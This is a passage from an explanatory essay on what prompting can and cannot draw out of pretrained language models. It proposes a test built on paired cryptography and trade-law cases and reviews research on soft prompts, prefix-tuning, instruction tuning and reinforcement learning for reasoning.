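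A question about an export ban may have both problems. Lawyers might share a mistaken belief about how encryption works, and whether a measure is "necessary" is partly a value judgement. So even if a model's verdicts were consistent, that would be weak evidence that they are correct.

### A test for the encryption question

For a convincing test of the cryptographer-and-lawyer question, cryptographers and trade lawyers could write 60 pairs of short cases about real algorithms. The two cases in a pair would have the same ban and wording but name different algorithms, which would differ in one technical respect that reverses the verdict. For example, one algorithm's design might be fully public while the other's is still secret. Lawyers debated the public availability of encryption at length in the 1990s, so most pairs should depend on less familiar facts. The specialists would record the verdict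 and the deciding fact for each case before anyone runs a model, and drop cases on which they disagree.

The experimenters could use 20 pairs to choose prompts and hold out the other 40 for the test. They would need a base model with public training data.

1. *Check the parts.* Ask the model about the legal rule and the technical fact separately. Keep only the pairs for which it knows both.
2. *Check novelty.* Search the training data for documents that mention the algorithm together with trade law, and have specialists read the matches. Drop any pair whose deciding link already appears there.
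3. *Compare prompts.* Give the model the bare question, the joint opinion by a cryptographer and a trade lawyer, and the same opinion by an accountant and a trade lawyer. Draw the same number of answers from each prompt, and grade all of them or a random sample.
4. *Measure leakage.* Show the joint opinion's opening to lawyers without technical training and ask which technical fact will decide the case.
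5. *Find a reference point.* Train a soft prompt, and separately about 100 of the model's parameters, on joint opinions from other pairs of fields, such as medicine and patent law.
6. *Grade blind.* Mix the model's answers with answers by pairs of human specialists, and with fluent answers that contain a deliberate error. Have a cryptographer and a lawyer grade each one separately, then together.

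An answer should count only if the verdict is right and follows from the technical fact. A pair should count only if the model succeeds on both cases, so a model that always gives the same verdict would score zero. A model that guesses would get both verdicts right in a quarter of the pairs. If all 40 sealed pairs remain in the test and the model answers each case once, guessing would produce 16 or more correct pairs only about 3% of the time. The graders' response to the deliberate errors would show how far to trust their other judgements.

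The pattern of results matters more than the score for any one prompt.

| Bare question | Joint opinion with a cryptographer | Light training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds or fails | The prompt drew out the combination, provided it passed the leakage check |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The model probably had the capability or was close to it, and the prompt missed it |
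| Fails | Fails | Fails | Unclear, since another prompt or more training might still work |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The model needed no special prompt |

If the opinion with the accountant works as well as the one with the cryptographer, the document's form helped the model, not the mention of a second field. If only the cryptographer's version works, the prompt probably helped by naming the field, and the model's own contribution was only to find the relevant fact within it.

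## What can prompting not reach, and what does further training add?

A prompt can make a pretrained model behave like one of the sources it learned to predict, and sometimes like a combination of them. Other behaviour seems out of reach unless the prompt supplies the missing knowledge. Further training can produce a wider range of behaviour because it changes the weights. Researchers disagree about how often training with rewards creates new abilities rather than only making existing ones reliable.

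### A prompt can pick out one coin

The formula for author inference describes an ideal predictor, which weighs each possible author by how well they fit the context. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, study such predictors using coins instead of authors. In pretraining, a small network sees many sequences of flips. Each sequence comes from a different coin, whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. After h heads in n flips, the best possible prediction is

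p(heads next) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose a prompter wants the network to predict flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prompt of three tails, the network predicts heads with 20% probability. But if the next flip is heads, the prediction jumps to 33%, even though the coin hasn't changed. After a prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads, the prediction is also 20%, but one more head raises it only to 20.8%. In general, a long enough prompt brings an ideal predictor close to the best possible predictions for any single task that pretraining covered.

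Now suppose someone secretly picks either a coin that lands heads 20% of the time or one that does so 80% of the time, and keeps flipping it. Both coins were possible in pretraining, yet no sequence of flips, used as a prompt, can make the ideal predictor good at this game. The table shows each predictor's probability of heads on the next flip.

| Flips so far | Best prediction for the two-coin game | Pretrained predictor, no prompt | Pretrained predictor, prompt of 49 heads and 49 tails |
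|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 head | 68% | 67% | 50.5% |
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 76% | 58% | 51% |
| 10 heads | 80% | 92% | 55% |

To do well, a predictor must split its probability between a strong bias toward heads and a strong bias toward tails, with none in between. After any set of flips, the pretrained predictor's distribution over biases has a single peak and falls off on either side. A balanced prompt concentrates that distribution around a fair coin, while a prompt of mostly tails rules out the coin that lands heads 80% of the time.

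Genewein and colleagues confirmed this with a small transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. For the single 20% coin, a soft prompt of six vectors matched the best possible predictor, but the best of the 64 possible six-flip prompts did not. For the two-coin game, no soft prompt was good enough, even with 25 vectors. Training all the weights worked for both networks.

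The limit of prompting depends on what pretraining covered. A prompter can describe the two-coin game in ordinary language, and some people who wrote the training text presumably reason correctly about such games. A prompt can then select the whole game as a single task.

Genewein and colleagues describe a second limit, which matters more for rare combinations. If a task requires behaviour unlike anything in pretraining, an ideal predictor gives it no probability, so no prompt can select it. They acknowledge that it is hard to say which behaviours these are for a large language model. For the question about the encryption ban, if a few authors combine the two fields, a prompt can select one of them. If there are none, the prompter has to hope the model has learned the two fields as separate features it can combine.

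*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that small transformers in simple settings generally came closer to the ideal predictor with more pretraining and longer contexts. Nobody has a comparable ideal predictor for real text, so experiments with coins can show that a limit exists but not where it lies for a large model.

### What a prefix can change inside a transformer

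Another line of research studies the transformer's internal computation. A transformer moves information between tokens through *attention*. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of information from the tokens available to it, with weights that add up to one. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) analyses how a prefix placed before the input affects these weights. The paper considers *prefix-tuning*, which inserts trained vectors at every layer. Prefix-tuning is at least as powerful as a soft prompt, which is at least as powerful as an ordinary text prompt, so a limit on prefix-tuning applies to all three.

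A prefix competes with the input for attention. If it takes a share s of a token's attention, then

new weight on an input token = old weight × (1 − s)

Suppose an attention head gives three input tokens attention weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a prefix takes half the attention. The weights become 30%, 15% and 5%. The first token still gets twice as much attention as the second, and no prefix can change that ratio. The head's output becomes a mixture of its old output and a term that depends on the prefix, which shifts the result in a certain direction. Training the model's parameters can change the ratios.

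Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training a prefix instead gave 0%. The original network had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse this.

They then pretrained a 40-layer transformer on four tasks without telling it which one to do, so it picked among them more or less at random. They trained a prefix of ten positions for each of these tasks and for two new ones. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

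| Task | In pretraining? | No prefix | Prefix trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort in ascending order | Yes | 17% | 100% |
| Sort in descending order | Yes | 23% | 100% |
| Add one to each digit | Yes | 34% | 100% |
| Add two to each digit | Yes | 25% | 100% |
| Sort in ascending order, then add one | No | 0% | 93% |
| Replace each digit with the number of times it occurs | No | 0% | 1% |

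The result for sorting and then adding one is encouraging for combining skills. The network had never seen the combination and never produced it without a prefix, but a prefix could get the network to perform it with the weights fixed. A suitable two-layer transformer can solve the last task exactly, but the task needs counting, which none of the four pretraining tasks had taught.

The prefix for the combined task was trained on correct examples of that task, so it may have supplied the choice of skills and their order. This could explain why it worked even though the separately trained soft prompts for digit operations described earlier failed when used together. A single prefix trained on the whole task doesn't have to work alongside another that it wasn't trained with. Because the prefix was trained on the task, the 93% is also little evidence of whether a person could find a written prompt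 with the same effect.

The proof that a prefix can't change the ratios of attention holds exactly only within one layer. By changing that layer's output, the prefix also changes what the next layer receives and attends to. Petrov and colleagues argue that these later effects are nonetheless more restricted than those of full training. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) argues that prefixes often perform badly in practice because they compete with the input, not because attention is fixed. A long prefix takes much of the attention away from the input, while a short one has little effect on a long input.

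A related theorem in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that a one-layer transformer with fixed weights can't learn certain small sets of examples from a soft prompt. The problem arises when two examples share a token but need different outputs for it.

### When the prompt contains the whole function

A year later, Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved a result that seems to contradict their earlier one. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) shows that prefix-tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. Similarly, *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a fixed-size transformer that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt.

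The proof by Petrov and colleagues in effect turns the prompt into a lookup table that pairs possible inputs with the outputs wanted for them. The actual input attends most strongly to the entries it resembles, so the head returns approximately the right output. Petrov writes in his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), that he had set out to prove a fundamental limit on prompting and ended up proving himself wrong. He explains that this result doesn't contradict the earlier limit, because the earlier proof concerns how the input tokens attend to each other, which the prompt can't rearrange, while the later one uses only how the input attends to the prompt.

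Such tables can be enormous. Suppose a function takes one number between 0 and 1, its output never changes faster than its input, and we want an error of at most 0.01. A table with 50 evenly spaced entries is enough. For a function of ten such numbers, a table with the same spacing needs 50¹⁰ entries, about 100 quadrillion. The 2024 paper gives formal bounds on how long a prefix must be to reach a given precision.

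The proofs also use weights that the researchers chose for the purpose. Petrov ignores the limited precision of computers and the normalisation layers of real transformers, and he leaves open whether models trained on Internet text have this universal property. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate any sufficiently smooth function if it gets the right soft prompt, which shows how little such results depend on pretraining.

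Genewein and colleagues similarly found in experiments that a soft prompt made an untrained transformer predict coin flips almost as well as the ideal predictor, though its accuracy fell quickly on sequences longer than those used to train the prompt. A soft prompt's success therefore doesn't prove that pretraining taught the skill. An experimenter can check whether it did by training a soft prompt of the same size on a copy of the network with random weights.

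A prompt that works like a lookup table is no help with a rare combination of knowledge, because whoever filled in the table already had the answers. An ordinary prompt can also contain much of the knowledge a model appears to have. Petrov cites a test in which large commercial models translated Kalamang, a language with a single grammar book, almost as well as humans after receiving parts of the book in the prompt. A later study found that the models relied on the book's translated example sentences and made little effective use of its grammar explanations.

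### What instruction tuning adds

The limits proved for small networks don't show how much further training helps a real language model. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, compare base models given worked examples with instruction-tuned versions of the same models given none. They did the instruction tuning themselves, training 90 models, so they knew what each had been tuned on. The base models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

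Base and instruction-tuned models tended to do well on the same tasks. Their scores were most alike on tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. The instruction-tuning data contained nothing closely similar to these tasks. The researchers counted a task as solved if a model did clearly better than guessing. The instruction-tuned models solved no task that the base models couldn't solve when given examples.

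Base and instruction-tuned models also had similar weaknesses. Both did badly on prompts translated into Scottish Gaelic, and both got worse when neutral labels such as "Input 1" replaced informative ones such as "Premise". Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data limit what instruction-tuned models can do, just as they limit base models. Tuning mostly helps on tasks similar to those used for tuning, though this trend was not statistically significant in the experiment that varied the tuning tasks one group at a time.

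The evidence is weaker than the conclusion, because the two sets of scores would be perfectly correlated even if tuning added ten points on every task. The claim about a limit therefore rests mainly on a handful of BIG-bench tasks and on small, older models. The researchers acknowledge that some of the test questions may have been in the pretraining data. The study also doesn't cover training with rewards, which now makes up a large part of post-training.

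A base model's score when prompted with examples may also understate its abilities. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) pointed out that GPT-3 with worked examples did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned for each task. Either the extra size had added hardly any ability, or the prompts had failed to bring out what GPT-3 could do. In a later note, nost cited work in which trained prompts made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, which supports the second explanation.

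Comparisons between models also mix up recognising a task with being able to do it. As nost observed, larger models improve at both, and people tend to credit the whole gain to ability. The same problem arises when a tuned model beats its base model, because instruction tuning is largely practice at recognising what people want.

### Does training with rewards create abilities?

In *reinforcement learning* on problems with checkable answers, a model attempts each problem many times. Software rewards the attempts that reach the right answer, and training makes similar text more likely. If every attempt fails, the software has nothing to reward, which suggests that the method can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally.

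Interconnects argues for this view by comparing amounts of data. Developers previously tried to teach models mathematics with up to 14.3 million examples of instructions and solutions, whereas reinforcement learning achieved better results with a few thousand problems. That seems too little material to teach much mathematics, so the training must bring out ability the model already had. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a model writes many attempts at each problem and learns from all of them. Interconnects also accepts that post-training can teach new skills, and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

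Yue and colleagues (2025) tested the question by giving models many attempts, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with rewards solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt. With a large number of attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

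1 − (1 − p)^k

An example with two problems shows how the order can reverse.

| | Base model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Trained model, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 2% | 80% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 0.01% | 92% | 2.5% |

Training made the model far more useful on problem A, but it nearly eliminated a rare approach that would have solved problem B. Sharpened sampling had a similar but much smaller effect in the tests described earlier. Training with rewards could therefore remove the answers that people looking for rare combinations want to find.

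But a success after hundreds of attempts may be a lucky guess. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues inspected some of the base models' written solutions and found valid reasoning, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole result. They also found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions could extend the range of problems it solved. The limit they describe therefore applies to the kinds of reinforcement learning they tested, not to further training in general.

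In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) challenged the conclusion by training for much longer and on more varied tasks. They reported that their model solved some problems on which the starting model failed in every attempt. The starting model had already been post-trained for reasoning, so the result concerns what more reinforcement learning adds to such a model and doesn't directly measure what a base model could do.

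*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan et al., 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan and colleagues invented operations on strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that the model could not know them from pretraining. After the model had learned each operation separately, they rewarded it for correctly applying one operation to the result of another. It then also improved at problems that nested more operations than it had practised. Rewarding it for single operations did not have this effect, and training it to copy correct solutions to nested problems worked much less well. This suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a general way of combining skills, provided that the training problems require the model to combine them.

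Whether further training adds a new ability depends partly on whether one looks at single steps or whole problems. Suppose a base model gets each step right half the time. It then solves a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model solves 36% of such problems. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now solve problems that it would not have solved before in any realistic number of attempts. The findings of Yue and colleagues can therefore be right for problems with few steps, and those of their critics for problems with many.

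A prompt could in principle have the same effect on each step, as "Alright" did to a small extent on competition problems. But a fixed prompt has to work for every step of every problem, while training can adjust the model's choices separately in thousands of situations. However, Genewein and colleagues cite research in which models generalised better from information in the prompt than from the same information learned through training.

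### Why had models not connected distant findings?

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models that have memorised so much of human knowledge had not made a discovery by connecting facts from different fields. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much medicine would notice that a finding in one area suggests a treatment in another.

The failures on two-hop questions partly answer this question. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, gave a different explanation in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). People keep thinking about old problems when they aren't working on them, whereas a language model computes nothing between requests and keeps nothing from one request to the next. He proposed a program that repeatedly picks two ideas at random, has a model look for a connection, and has a second model discard the worthless ones. The program would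 add the best results to its store of ideas.

Most of the computation in such a program would be wasted. A million findings form about 500 billion pairs. If one pair in a billion holds a valuable connection, there are 500 to find. A critic that accepts all 500, but also accepts one in every million worthless pairs, would return about 500,000 false positives along with them. Gwern accepts that the search would be expensive, but suggests that developers might still want to pay for it because the results could become training data for other models.

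His proposal implies that finding the right question is as much of a problem as having the knowledge to answer it. Someone who writes a prompt about cryptography and trade law has already chosen one pair of fields out of a vast number.

Patel asked the question before developers reported new results in mathematics and science in 2026. Those results weaken its premise, but they don't show that a base model would have produced them with the right prompt. A proof may depend on theorems learned in pretraining, methods strengthened by rewards, a search through thousands of attempts, and software or people that rejected the failures. The finished proof alone doesn't show whether the model finds such proofs often or almost never.

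Mathematics suits this approach because software can check a formal proof without a reference proof to compare it with. Training with rewards can then reinforce a valid proof whether or not any person would have written it. Hubinger and colleagues describe prompting as limited to what some conceivable person or group could have produced, and this training removes that limit. In science, the check may be an experiment that takes months, so a developer can test far fewer ideas.

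Neither kind of check is available for a legal opinion on an encryption ban. Developers could reward a model for predicting how tribunals decided past cases, but a model can predict a verdict correctly for the wrong reasons, and few past cases depend on the properties of a cipher. They could instead train it on problems that combine other fields and have checkable answers, as Yuan and colleagues did with strings, and hope that the habit of combining knowledge carries over to law.
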